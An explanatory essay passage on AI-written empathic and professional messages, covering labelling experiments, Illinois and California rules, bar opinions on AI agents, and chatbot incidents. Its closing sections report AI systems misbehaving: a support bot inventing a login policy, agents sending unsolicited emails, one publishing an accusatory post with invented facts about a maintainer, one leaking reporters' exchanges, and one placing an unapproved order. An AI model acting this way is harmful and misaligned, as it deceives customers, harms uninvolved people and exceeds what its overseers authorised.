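Laboratory studies, like the Duke survey but unlike Koko's data, can separate the effect of a reply's wording from the effect of who people believe wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak of the University of Southern California asked people to describe a difficult situation in their lives. Some then received a reply from another participant, and others from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. The researchers kept the replies to a similar length and labelled each as written by a person or by AI, sometimes falsely.

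The table gives average ratings out of 7 from 455 recipients. The figures come from cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean statistics exercise that reanalyses the study's data.

| | AI wrote it | A person wrote it | Label said AI | Label said human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 5.74 | 5.17 | 5.13 | 5.81 |
| Thought the reply accurate | 5.92 | 5.24 | 5.44 | 5.75 |
| Felt connected to the responder | 4.71 | 4.07 | 3.94 | 4.88 |

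Replies written by AI made people feel more heard, by 0.57 points, but labelling a reply as AI made them feel less heard, by 0.68. The label had the same effect whether AI or a human wrote the reply, so the two effects can be added. An honestly labelled AI reply would score about 5.4 and an honestly labelled human one about 5.5. In USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*, Wakslak says the two effects essentially cancel out.

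The AI label lowered people's sense of connection by 0.94 points, about three times as much as it lowered perceived accuracy (0.31 points). People who thought AI had answered them still mostly agreed that the reply described their situation correctly, but they had less of a sense that somebody was at the other end.

The human responders had no training, and many offered practical advice, while the AI gave only emotional support. A good therapist might have done better than either.

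Matan Rubin and colleagues isolated the label's effect more strictly in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote every reply, and the researchers varied only whether it was labelled as human or AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them, when they believed a person had written them. The effect held for short and long replies, quick and delayed ones, and different language models. It came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, as one would expect if people were responding to the belief that someone felt for them.

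Rubin and colleagues also found that participants valued replies labelled as human less when they suspected, unprompted, that AI had helped. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, some participants would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot.

Crediting a message to both a person and AI may not help much. In the first study in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated advice credited to both a human and AI as less empathic than advice credited to a human alone, and no more empathic than advice credited to AI alone. Recipients may therefore react to a reviewed draft labelled with a phrase like Koko's "co-written" as if no person had been involved. By contrast, readers of the remote-working emails hardly penalised JT for using AI to refine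 his own thoughts, but they had not turned to him for comfort.

### Choosing a machine and being given one

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, labelled every reply truthfully and let people choose its source. In the first three of their four studies, participants imagined painful or happy events and chose a human reply 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies they chose as more empathic than the human ones. The AI's lead was much smaller when the human replies were better. It was 0.83 points out of 7 in the second study, where undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies, and 0.18 in the third, which used human replies selected for quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders.

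This design is limited because participants rated an AI reply only after asking for one. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, avoided this limitation by using random assignment. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or with AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other and told them which they had got. Each pair exchanged messages for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the next.

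Wenger and colleagues found that people rated AI support above human support only if they had chosen AI. Those who had wanted a person but got AI saw no such advantage. This is probably the most useful result in the literature for a clinic or charity, since someone who writes to a named therapist or volunteer has already chosen a person. It gives the organisation little reason to send an AI reply instead.

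### Whether the comfort lasts

People gave nearly all of these ratings within minutes of a single exchange. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) report six studies with 3,341 participants in which support from AI improved well-being after small slights and rude remarks. They measured well-being immediately after the support and say they do not know how long the effects last or whether they extend to more serious troubles.

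The longer studies are less encouraging. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term improvements in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials stopped following people within eight weeks, so few could have detected a lasting benefit if there was one. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner* cites a two-week experiment with 296 first-year university students in which talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness less than talking to another student did.

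*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports on a three-week study of 1,364 people, some of whom discussed personal matters with an agreeable, flattering AI. Those who did felt slightly more understood by the AI over time, but mood and other measures taken after each conversation stayed flat or declined slightly. The feeling of being understood largely didn't carry over outside their conversations with the AI.

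Talking to an AI about personal matters seems to change whom people prefer to confide in. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Non-personal topics made almost no difference. These figures come from survey answers, not records of whom people later confided in. Still, a therapist whose software comforts clients between sessions should want to know whether clients raise less in the sessions as a result.

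### Real comfort and false beliefs

Suppose a man tells a support line at three in the morning that his marriage is ending, and the reply calms him enough to sleep. On one view, the comfort was real because he slept, and it shouldn't matter whether a person or software wrote the reply. Wenger and colleagues set out a version of this view, which judges empathy by whether the recipient feels cared for. It has practical appeal because software is available at any hour and doesn't get worn out by people's problems.

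On the opposing view, it matters why he slept. If the reply calmed him because he thought a stranger had stayed up to answer him, and no one had, then the service relieved him by deceiving him. The Rubin experiments support this view. Identical words comforted people less when labelled as AI-written, so some of the comfort must have come from believing that a person wrote them. The sincerity argument about condolences is stronger here, because this man asked for help and may act on his false belief, such as by waiting for the kind stranger to write again.

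A service that judges its messages by satisfaction scores also has an incentive to say that a person wrote them when a chatbot did. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* found that replies to medical questions got the highest empathy ratings when a chatbot had written them but readers were told that a physician had.

Recipients who know that software wrote to them and still feel better have not been deceived. In the Yin experiment, disclosure removed the AI's advantage over an untrained person, leaving the two about level. That is acceptable for a service when the alternative is no reply at all. The larger loss is in connection, which no honest wording of the label can restore.

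Some people lose nothing when an organisation discloses that AI wrote a message. Participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments expected a human listener to be more supportive than AI but also more judgmental. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people worried less about being thought badly of after getting support from AI, and that this was why they felt better. Someone ashamed of a relapse or a debt may be comforted because she knows she isn't talking to a person. Her comfort depends on a true belief, so the objection about deceit doesn't apply.

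Disclosure has limits, though. People in distress have to be able to understand it, and "Koko Bot" probably wasn't clear enough. Disclosure also doesn't help someone who wanted a human to reply and learns that an AI did. Asking people beforehand which they would prefer would serve them better than labelling an AI reply they never requested.

Hiding the use of AI also harms people other than the recipient. Rubin and colleagues found that once users suspect that replies come from a machine, they value the genuine ones less. Anat Perry, one of the researchers, warns in Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that people may stop seeing messages as sincere as they come to assume that AI writes all of them. A Koko volunteer who spent ten minutes writing her own reply would have it valued less because someone else had sent an AI draft without saying so.

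None of these studies tested therapy. A therapist knows the client's history, notices when her account changes, and has to act if the client is in danger. A reply can score 5.7 out of 7 for making someone feel heard without addressing the fact that she has stopped taking her medication. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* similarly argues that suitable language and accountable care need to be assessed separately.

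### What Illinois lets a therapist delegate

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect on 1 August 2025, writes some of these distinctions into law. Its sponsor, Representative Bob Morgan, was worried about chatbots that pass themselves off as therapists. In Capitol Fax's *It's a law* (2025), he says that people in crisis "unknowingly turned to AI for help" and that it pushed them towards dangerous behaviour. The act also governs how licensed therapists use AI in their own practices, with different rules for clerical help, clinical recommendations and conversation with clients.

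| Task | Examples | What the act says |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative support | Appointment reminders, billing, general messages about logistics | AI may help; the professional keeps full responsibility |
| Supplementary support | Therapy notes, anonymised data on progress, lists of referrals | AI may help on the same terms; recorded or transcribed sessions also need written notice and consent |
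| Recommendations and treatment plans | A proposed course of therapy | AI may generate them only if the professional reviews and approves them |
| Therapeutic communication | Guidance, reassurance, empathy in response to distress | AI may not interact directly with the client |

The act also forbids therapists to let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions or mental states. On a plain reading, the ban on detection rules out software that warns a therapist when a client's overnight email sounds suicidal, even though the warning would bring a human in sooner.

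Consent must be specific, written and revocable. Accepting broad terms of use that mention AI among other things does not count, so Morris's argument, which relies on the standard user agreement, would fail under this definition. After a hearing, the state regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done.

If a client emails her therapist to say that she had a panic attack before work, and an AI agent replies with reassurance, the therapist has broken the law. Labelling the message as AI-written or reading a sample of such replies afterwards would not make this legal. The law therefore rules out autonomous sending and sampled supervision for anything therapeutic, though an agent could still move her appointment.

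The act is less clear about a reply that AI drafts and the therapist approves. The AI has not interacted with the client directly, which suggests that the therapist may send it. But the act lets therapists use AI only for administrative and supplementary support, and its definitions of both exclude therapeutic communication, which includes written messages. On that stricter reading, a therapist may not use AI even to tidy the wording of a reassuring email he wrote himself. A cautious therapist would write that email without AI until the regulator or a court settles the point.

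There is a fair reason to let a therapist approve an AI-written treatment plan but perhaps not an AI-written sentence of comfort. He can check the plan against his training and the client's notes, and it is no worse because an AI drafted it. But the labelling experiments suggest that comfort is worth more to the client if it comes from the therapist, and approving an AI's words afterwards doesn't make them his. This reason is much weaker against human-at-your-side drafting, where the therapist has decided what to say, and a clearer law would permit that.

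The act exempts peer support, religious counselling and public self-help material. It defines peer support as encouragement from individuals with lived experience of mental health conditions or recovery from substance use. Koko's volunteers might well qualify, so the best-known case of AI-written emotional support could fall outside the strictest law on the subject. It is unclear whether a reply that GPT-3 wrote and a volunteer merely sent would count as support from an individual.

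### California's law and the psychologists' code

California relies more on disclosure. Its Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for company. Shi and colleagues write in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that the law requires an operator to disclose that the chatbot is AI when a reasonable person could be misled, and that it adds protections for vulnerable users. California's separate rule on patient messages doesn't require an AI notice if a licensed provider has reviewed the text.

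An adult in California can therefore choose to confide in a chatbot that is disclosed as AI, but an Illinois therapist cannot offer one to a client who would prefer it. That client may use ChatGPT instead, with no therapist responsible for its replies. Shi and colleagues report that about a quarter of American AI users have used AI for emotional support, often after starting with an ordinary task such as drafting an awkward email. They want disclosure rules to cover general-purpose chatbots explicitly and users to be told that their preference for human support may weaken over time.

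The American Psychological Association's ethics code takes a third approach, based on responsibility. It holds psychologists responsible for how they interpret a test, even when an automated service has scored it, and requires them to make sure that anyone to whom they delegate work can do it competently. The association's 2025 guidance on AI adds that psychologists should tell clients about the tools, obtain informed consent and keep the final judgement themselves. A psychologist who had told the woman with the panic attack about using AI to draft replies, and who carefully reviewed the draft, could probably satisfy both the code and the guidance but might still be breaking the law in Illinois.

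## What lawyers may hand to a machine when dealing with clients

Illinois's rules for therapists are new, but lawyers have long had rules on delegation because they have always relied on secretaries, investigators and *paralegals* (assistants who do legal work without a licence to practise law). When AI agents began writing to clients, American bar associations mostly responded by extending those rules.

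Each US state regulates its own lawyers. The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every state has adapted. The ABA and the state bars also issue ethics opinions that explain how the rules apply to new situations. These opinions are usually advisory, but a lawyer who ignores one will find it harder to argue later that they acted reasonably.

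### Five duties

| Duty | What it asks of the lawyer | How an agent's email could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (Model Rule 1.1) | Legal knowledge and skill, including an understanding of her tools | It gives the wrong deadline for suing |
| Confidentiality (1.6) | To keep private what she learns while representing a client, unless the client consents or an exception applies | It quotes one client's file in a letter to another |
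| Communication (1.4) | To keep the client informed and explain enough for him to decide | It summarises an offer but omits a condition |
| Supervision of non-lawyers (5.3) | Reasonable efforts to make assistants' conduct compatible with her own duties | Nobody has tested the agent or looks at what it sends |
| No unlicensed practice (5.5) | Not to help anyone without a licence to practise law | It tells a client whether to settle |

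The rule against unlicensed practice is hard to apply to software, since an agent cannot obtain a licence. Two Pennsylvania bar associations suggested in 2024 that a lawyer who lets an AI program give legal advice may be helping its programmer to practise law. That reasoning seems strained, because the programmer does not know the client, but like the other duties, it means in practice that legal advice has to come from a lawyer.

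Lawyers often say that a duty "cannot be delegated", which can mean either that the lawyer stays responsible for work someone else does or that she has to do the work herself. A paralegal can write to a client about a missing document, and the lawyer remains responsible for the letter. But the lawyer has to decide herself whether to advise a client to settle, and accepting the blame afterwards doesn't make up for not having thought about it. A firm that promises to take full responsibility for whatever its AI agent sends has therefore met only the first kind of duty.

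### What the American Bar Association asks

In July 2024 the American Bar Association published *Formal Opinion 512*, its first on generative AI. The opinion mostly concerns lawyers who use AI for research and drafting, but its approach to checking AI output also applies to letters.

Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the documents and found them accurate. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking than a general one, particularly if she has used it successfully before.

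This is close to sampled supervision, though the lawyer relies on the summaries herself and doesn't send them to anyone. It has the weakness of any sample: even if 50 summaries contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 6%. Under the opinion, however much lawyers test the AI, they may not leave it to AI alone to advise clients, negotiate their claims or do anything else that needs a lawyer's personal judgement.

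The ABA requires lawyers to tell clients about some uses of AI, but not all. A lawyer must disclose her use of AI if the client asks or if the client's agreement with the firm requires it. She needs the client's informed consent before she puts confidential information into a tool that may learn from it, and a standard paragraph in the firm's terms is not enough. She must also consult the client if the AI's output will influence an important decision in the case, such as when she relies on it to predict the outcome of a trial.

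This differs from California's law on patient messages, where the duty to disclose depends on whether a professional has reviewed the text. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer could send a reviewed, AI-drafted letter about paperwork without mentioning AI, but might have to disclose an AI prediction behind a letter she wrote herself. The ABA's approach tells clients more about how their lawyer reached her advice, but less about who wrote to them. However, the opinion recognises that some clients choose a lawyer for her particular skill and judgement, and may reasonably expect to know if she uses AI instead.

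### Chatbots that talk to prospective clients

Many law firms' websites have a chat window that takes details from people looking for a lawyer, a process called *intake*. In Opinion 24-1, the Florida Bar (2024) allowed firms to use AI for intake. It based its advice on an older opinion that lets non-lawyer staff conduct a first interview if they make clear that they are not lawyers, ask only for facts and refer legal questions to the lawyer. A firm that uses a chatbot must likewise tell people that they are communicating with an AI program and not with a lawyer or employee.

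The Florida Bar was especially wary of an "overly welcoming" chatbot. Whether someone is a client traditionally depends on whether she reasonably believes she is one, whatever the lawyer intended. If a chatbot tells an injured woman "we'll take care of this for you", the firm could have a client none of its lawyers has heard of. She might stop looking for a lawyer and miss the deadline to sue. The bar therefore wants clear disclaimers about what the lawyer has and has not agreed to do. It also suggests screening questions to identify people who already have a lawyer.

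The lawyer is responsible if the chatbot misleads people or communicates in an intrusive or coercive way. Businesses other than law firms can also be liable for what their chatbots say, as the next section explains.

A chatbot that can act as well as talk creates further risks. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) describes a lawyer who gives an agent the goal of signing a person up as a client. The agent divides this into tasks, such as collecting the person's details and drafting an engagement letter, which sets out the terms on which the lawyer will act. It might then send the letter without telling the lawyer, and the recipient could reasonably conclude that the lawyer now represented her. The letter might be perfectly drafted, so checking only its wording would reveal no problem.

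The Oregon bar recommends different checks for conversations and for actions. A chatbot's replies can go out immediately, but the software should notify a responsible lawyer, who should promptly review all of its communications and correct any misstatements. Trained staff can help. The bar says it would be prudent to require a lawyer's approval before an agent takes an action on its own, such as sending an email or letter. Under this advice, a firm could let its chatbot ask about an accident at midnight, but a lawyer would have to approve the engagement letter before it was sent.

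Oregon lawyers also may not solicit people who they know, or should know, are in no state to decide reasonably whether to hire a lawyer. A person might notice this state in a newly bereaved caller when a chatbot would not. The bar therefore advises lawyers to interview every prospective client before taking the case.

### Newer guidance on agents

The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers messages to existing clients as well as intake. Under the guidance, lawyers must not let an agent communicate legal advice without "meaningful lawyer supervision and review", or send client information outside the firm, including in automated messages, without "appropriate safeguards and human review".

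The guidance is stricter about courts than about clients. A lawyer must review and approve every document before it goes to a court, and an agent may not communicate with the court on its own. Automated messages to clients can be reviewed by someone who is not a lawyer, and it is not entirely clear whether the reviewer must read each message before it goes out. But the guidance elsewhere makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs", which suggests that checking a sample is not enough. A California firm whose agent sends appointment reminders that nobody has read would have to argue that approving the template and checking some of the messages counts as human review.

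The California bar also asks lawyers to limit an agent's access to files, because a badly configured agent could disclose one client's information while working for another. A lawyer who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot chooses what to reveal, but an agent connected to the firm's email and documents may have continuous access to every client's secrets.

In December 2026 the Florida Bar was considering a draft opinion on AI agents. As Robert (2026) reports in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, the draft says that agents should never negotiate claims, take depositions (sworn interviews of witnesses before a trial) or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's judgement. It also says that lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI and when an agent is recording a conversation. The bar's ethics committee had yet to vote on the draft, and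 a final vote was unlikely before spring 2027.

Most of this guidance interprets existing rules. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* says that AI creates no new ethical duties and only puts existing ones in a new setting. California's proposed changes to its professional rules would alter only the official comments on them, according to the Daily Journal's *New guidance proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice*. A lawyer whose agent wrote a harmful letter would therefore probably be charged with incompetence or poor supervision, not with breaking a rule about agents.

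There seems to be no reported case of that kind yet. Courts have punished lawyers mainly for filings that cite cases AI invented. EIN Presswire's *AI competence is no longer optional, judges tell Bar convention* (2026) describes a Mississippi case in which a new lawyer repeatedly filed documents full of such errors. The judge ordered her firm's partners to personally audit everything she had filed since joining.

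The lack of cases about letters to clients is weak evidence that the letters are sound. A judge and an opposing lawyer read a court filing, and the opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes. In May 2026 the Virginia State Bar's *VSB Seeks Comment on Proposed Legal Ethics Opinion 1902* raised the question of whether lawyers have a duty to tell the court about misstatements in an opponent's filing. A letter to a client usually has one reader, who hired a lawyer because he couldn't judge legal matters himself.

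### Whether an agent is like a paralegal

The main argument for letting agents write to clients is that lawyers already let paralegals do it. A lawyer doesn't read every email her paralegal sends about appointments and paperwork. She makes reasonable efforts to train and supervise the paralegal, and she deals with problems when they arise. If she takes the same care over an agent, it seems arbitrary to make her read everything it writes.

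Bar associations accept this comparison to different degrees. Florida's rule defines an assistant as "a person", so it does not literally cover software, but the Florida Bar treats the standards for assistants as useful guidance. It compares the risks of AI with those of relying on "inexperienced or overconfident" staff. The State Bar of California bases the duty to supervise agents on competence, so the duty applies whether or not an agent resembles an employee. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved in October, have one guideline for non-lawyers, vendors and automated systems and another for agentic AI and systems authorised to act.

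Before an agent writes to anybody, a firm can test it on 1,000 old client questions, which few paralegals would agree to answer. But the results may stop being valid when the vendor updates the model, because the new version can behave differently under the same name. This is why California wants lawyers to reassess their tools periodically.

Questioning an agent about a mistake is less useful than questioning a person. A paralegal who gave a client the wrong hearing date can explain that she misread the court's notice, and the lawyer can then check the other dates she took from it. An agent will also produce an explanation if asked, but it may be plausible without being the real cause of the mistake. A record of the documents the agent opened would be more reliable.

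Unlike a paralegal, an agent can't lose its job, so it lacks that reason to be careful. This matters less than it might seem, because the lawyer can be disciplined for either one's mistakes, which gives her a reason to test the agent and to stop using it if it does badly.

The most serious difference is that a good paralegal knows when to stop. If a client answers a message about an appointment by writing that he can't see the point of going on, she sets the appointment aside and fetches the lawyer, even if the firm has no rule about it. She also wouldn't send an engagement letter to a stranger just because her employer wanted more clients. A firm can give an agent rules for both situations, but only if someone anticipates those situations.

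An agent's mistakes are also harder to predict. A lawyer who has worked with many junior staff has a fair idea of what a new paralegal will get wrong and can check for it. An agent can answer a difficult question well and then fail at an easy one, so her experience is less help in deciding what to check. An agent can also repeat the same mistake to every client in a morning, whereas a paralegal might make it in two or three letters before a colleague noticed.

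Defenders of agents can reply that the rule on supervision requires the lawyer to make reasonable efforts and has never required an assistant to have good instincts. Under the ABA's model version, a lawyer who has made those efforts does not face discipline for every slip an assistant makes. She does face it if she ordered or approved the conduct, or knew about it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. People also miss deadlines and send letters to the wrong address. If a firm's records showed that its paralegals gave a wrong date in one message in 200 and its agent in one in 2,000, it would be odd to call the agent the less responsible choice.

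This reply is convincing for appointment dates, but what counts as reasonable effort depends on the assistant. A lawyer can let a paralegal with ten years' experience write emails unsupervised, but would be careless to let a new one do so. The California bar likewise expects more oversight as a system becomes more autonomous. A low error rate for dates is also weak evidence of how the agent would answer the client who couldn't see the point of going on, because a test set might not contain any messages like his.

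If an agent is like a paralegal, it may not give legal advice or negotiate a claim, because a paralegal may not do these things, however skilled she is. Better software would not change this unless the rules on who may practise law also changed.

Some people would welcome that change, since many can't afford a lawyer and sound advice from a machine might serve them better than none. Similarly, a neglected donor may be better off with an agent's letter than with no letter. That is a good reason to reconsider the rules for people without lawyers, but it doesn't justify a firm giving a machine's advice to a client who is already paying for a lawyer's judgement.

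### One client and three messages

Suppose a woman slips on a wet supermarket floor and breaks her wrist. At eleven one night she writes to a law firm through its website, asking whether she has a case and how long she has to sue.

Under the Florida and Oregon opinions, the firm's agent can reply before a lawyer has read anything. It must identify itself as AI and leave both of her questions to a lawyer, but it can ask when and where she fell. It should also ask for the supermarket's name before inviting her to tell the rest of the story. If the firm already represents the supermarket and she reveals that she was looking at her phone when she fell, the firm might have to drop the supermarket as a client, because lawyers owe some duties of confidentiality even to people they never take on.

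A lawyer or trained employee should then read the whole exchange promptly, because her time to sue might run out that week and the agent has rightly not told her so. The agent sends its messages autonomously, but this check is stricter than sampled supervision because someone reads every message afterwards. If the firm takes the case, the engagement letter needs human-in-the-loop review.

A month later she is a client, and the agent writes: "Your meeting is on Thursday at 3 p.m. Please bring your medical bills." The message involves no legal judgement, so reviewing a sample of such messages should satisfy a rule that requires reasonable efforts. In California the firm would be safer if a lawyer approved the wording once and the software filled in only the date and time.

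The agent's access needs limits too. The draft Florida opinion warns that an agent in charge of a lawyer's calendar might also read her emails, record meetings, notify those invited and write agendas, and that each step carries separate risks. If the agent used her emails to write the agenda for a settlement meeting and sent it to everyone invited, the opposing lawyer could learn the lowest sum her client would accept.

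The client replies, "Thursday is fine. The insurer has offered me $35,000. Should I take it?" The thread is about scheduling, but she is now asking for legal advice, so the agent has to stop and pass her email to the lawyer. A firm that authorises its agent by thread or by type of client could miss this, so the software has to check each message.

Suppose the lawyer thinks her client has a 60% chance of winning $90,000 at trial, and that the trial would cost $15,000 whatever the result. On average, going to trial is worth

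0.6 × $90,000 − $15,000 = $39,000,

which is more than the offer. If the chance is only 50%, the figure falls to $30,000 and the offer looks better. The advice therefore depends on a judgement about the chance of winning. It also depends on things the sum leaves out, such as whether the client can wait two years for the money or dreads being questioned in court.

AI can find similar cases, do the arithmetic and help with the wording. If the 60% came from an AI tool, Opinion 512 would require the lawyer to discuss that with her client, who makes the final decision about settling. Any arrangement that lets the advice go out unread would break the rules. Human-in-the-loop review can meet them if the lawyer reaches her own view of the case. The Boston oncologists' edited replies suggest that this is harder when she starts from a draft that already recommends accepting. It is safer for her to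 decide on the advice first and then use the software to help explain it.

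## AI agents that write to customers and strangers with nobody checking

The case for letting AI agents write without human review should be strongest in customer service, where the same questions arrive at all hours and mostly concern facts the company has already written down. A passenger who asks an airline about a fare, for example, relies on it far less than a client relies on a lawyer. She needs a correct answer more than care or judgement. She can often check the answer against the airline's published terms, and if it is wrong, a refund repairs most of the damage.

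### An airline's chatbot and a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to an Air Canada page that said customers could not claim the fare after travelling.

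Moffatt bought tickets there and back for C$1,630.36 and applied for the refund within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the linked page. Moffatt did not accept the airline's offer of a C$200 coupon, and the dispute went to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission".

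Rivers treated the claim as one of *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and suffer a loss as a result. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its chatbot's answer was misleading, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the tickets should have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

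This reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked, which Air Canada never explained. The exchange took place before ChatGPT was released, so an employee may well have written the misleading sentence. The airline was liable because it had put the answer on its own website and could check it, while the customer could not. A chatbot also has no money, so if the airline could have passed the blame to it, Moffatt would have had nobody to claim from.

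The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly, relying on terms in its contract with passengers without giving the tribunal a copy. A company that showed the court a clear term telling customers not to rely on its chatbot might do better, although a judge could reasonably question why the company offered customers a chatbot it told them not to rely on.

### A policy that did not exist

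In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, kept getting logged out when they switched devices. Fortune reports that they contacted customer support and received an email from "Sam", who told them this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. In the email, which eWeek quotes, "Sam" wrote that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

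Sam was an AI system, and Anysphere had no such policy. Users shared the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, and many customers then cancelled. CX Network reports that Anysphere later said the information was wrong and attributed it to a "hallucination", the term for a plausible but false statement produced by a language model.

The email was easy to believe because it explained something that was actually happening. Customers couldn't disprove it by checking the published terms, which might not yet have included a new policy. But almost any employee who knew the product would have stopped the email. Anysphere could also have had the agent answer only from the company's written policies and pass other questions to a person, though the software would have had to detect when no written policy applied.

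### What a refund leaves unrepaired

Moffatt recovered the money almost 15 months after applying for it. The award included nothing for the time Moffatt spent on emails and a legal claim in the months after a death. It also depended on a screenshot Moffatt had kept, and a passenger without one would have struggled to prove what the chatbot had said.

Most people who lose a few hundred dollars this way never bring a claim, so companies have less incentive to check what their agents write. Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 500 passengers, who lose C$651 each, and five of them go to a tribunal and win C$812 each. The airline pays C$4,060, while the passengers have lost C$325,500. Bad publicity may cost a company more than the claims do, as it did Anysphere, but only if a customer's complaint attracts attention.

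A company that sends customers AI answers no employee has checked could do better by honouring them. If Air Canada had paid the C$651 in February 2023 and corrected its chatbot, it would have spent less than the tribunal ordered, and its customer would have avoided a year of argument. A business can budget for such refunds, much as shops budget for returns.

The airline can send first and pay for mistakes later because the passenger lost money and can get it back. That wouldn't work for the parents in the medical simulation, whose child had ketoacidosis. They needed the right advice that day, and no later payment would have replaced it. It also wouldn't work for a charity that praises the care on the ward where Robert waited most of a night for a bed. The charity can apologise to his widow, but it has nothing to refund.

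### Messages to people who had not asked

Moffatt and Cursor's users had contacted the companies first, but agents have also begun to write to people who have never dealt with the organisations running them.

One such organisation is Sage, a nonprofit whose AI Village project gives AI agents computers, email accounts and open-ended goals. On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was "Do random acts of kindness". *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) uses the project's logs to reconstruct what happened. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers and emailed three of them within half an hour. One was Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language. The agent praised his work in some detail and told him that the email came from an AI system.

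Pike wrote publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Much of his anger was about the AI industry's spending and its effect on the environment, so his reaction doesn't clearly show how people feel about such emails. But two other programmers, Guido van Rossum and Dan Abramov, also complained, according to the project's summary in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. The thank-you note was correctly labelled as AI-written and apparently accurate. Its weakness was that nobody at Sage had decided to thank Pike, and the label made this plain.

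Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied that the project had told its agents not to send unsolicited emails. He conceded that it should probably have done so when they began writing to organisations. In two weeks that autumn, the agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained factual errors, though most also went to addresses the agents had made up. Binksmith argued that researchers can learn how well agents do real work only by letting them deal with the real world, and Gizmodo reports that he still thought the experiment worthwhile. That is a reason to give agents some contact with people, but Sage could have recruited volunteers to receive the emails.

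Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, suffered a more serious harm in February 2026. An AI agent offered a change to the code and Shambaugh turned it down (Willison, 2026). According to PC Gamer, the task was open only to human contributors because the project had set it aside for beginners to learn from. The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and included invented facts.

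In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its post. This is only his impression, but it suggests that the post did him some damage. The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair using quotes from him that AI had made up. It later withdrew the article and admitted the fault.

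The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the post. The Decoder reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment", apologised, and claimed not to have commissioned the attack or read it before publication. The operator said that when the agent reported a comment, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". Nobody has been able to verify any of this. Shambaugh puts the chance at 75% that the agent acted without instruction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the post, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent.

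An agent called Gaskell did harm on a smaller scale in March 2026 when, while pitching a story to a reporter at the news site Semafor, it disclosed the names of some other reporters it had offered the same "exclusive" and parts of its exchanges with them. The story was about a networking event that seven agents were organising under the supervision of three people. Khubair Nazir, the student behind the project, said the agents didn't know the difference between public and private conversation. Another agent on the team had lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

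Three people supervising seven agents is a far higher ratio than one manager to an agent with 1,000 donors. But supervising an agent is different from approving its messages, and Gaskell's disclosures still went out. They exposed the other reporters, who weren't part of the conversation. A charity's agent that has been told about a donor's dying husband could make the same mistake, with far worse results.

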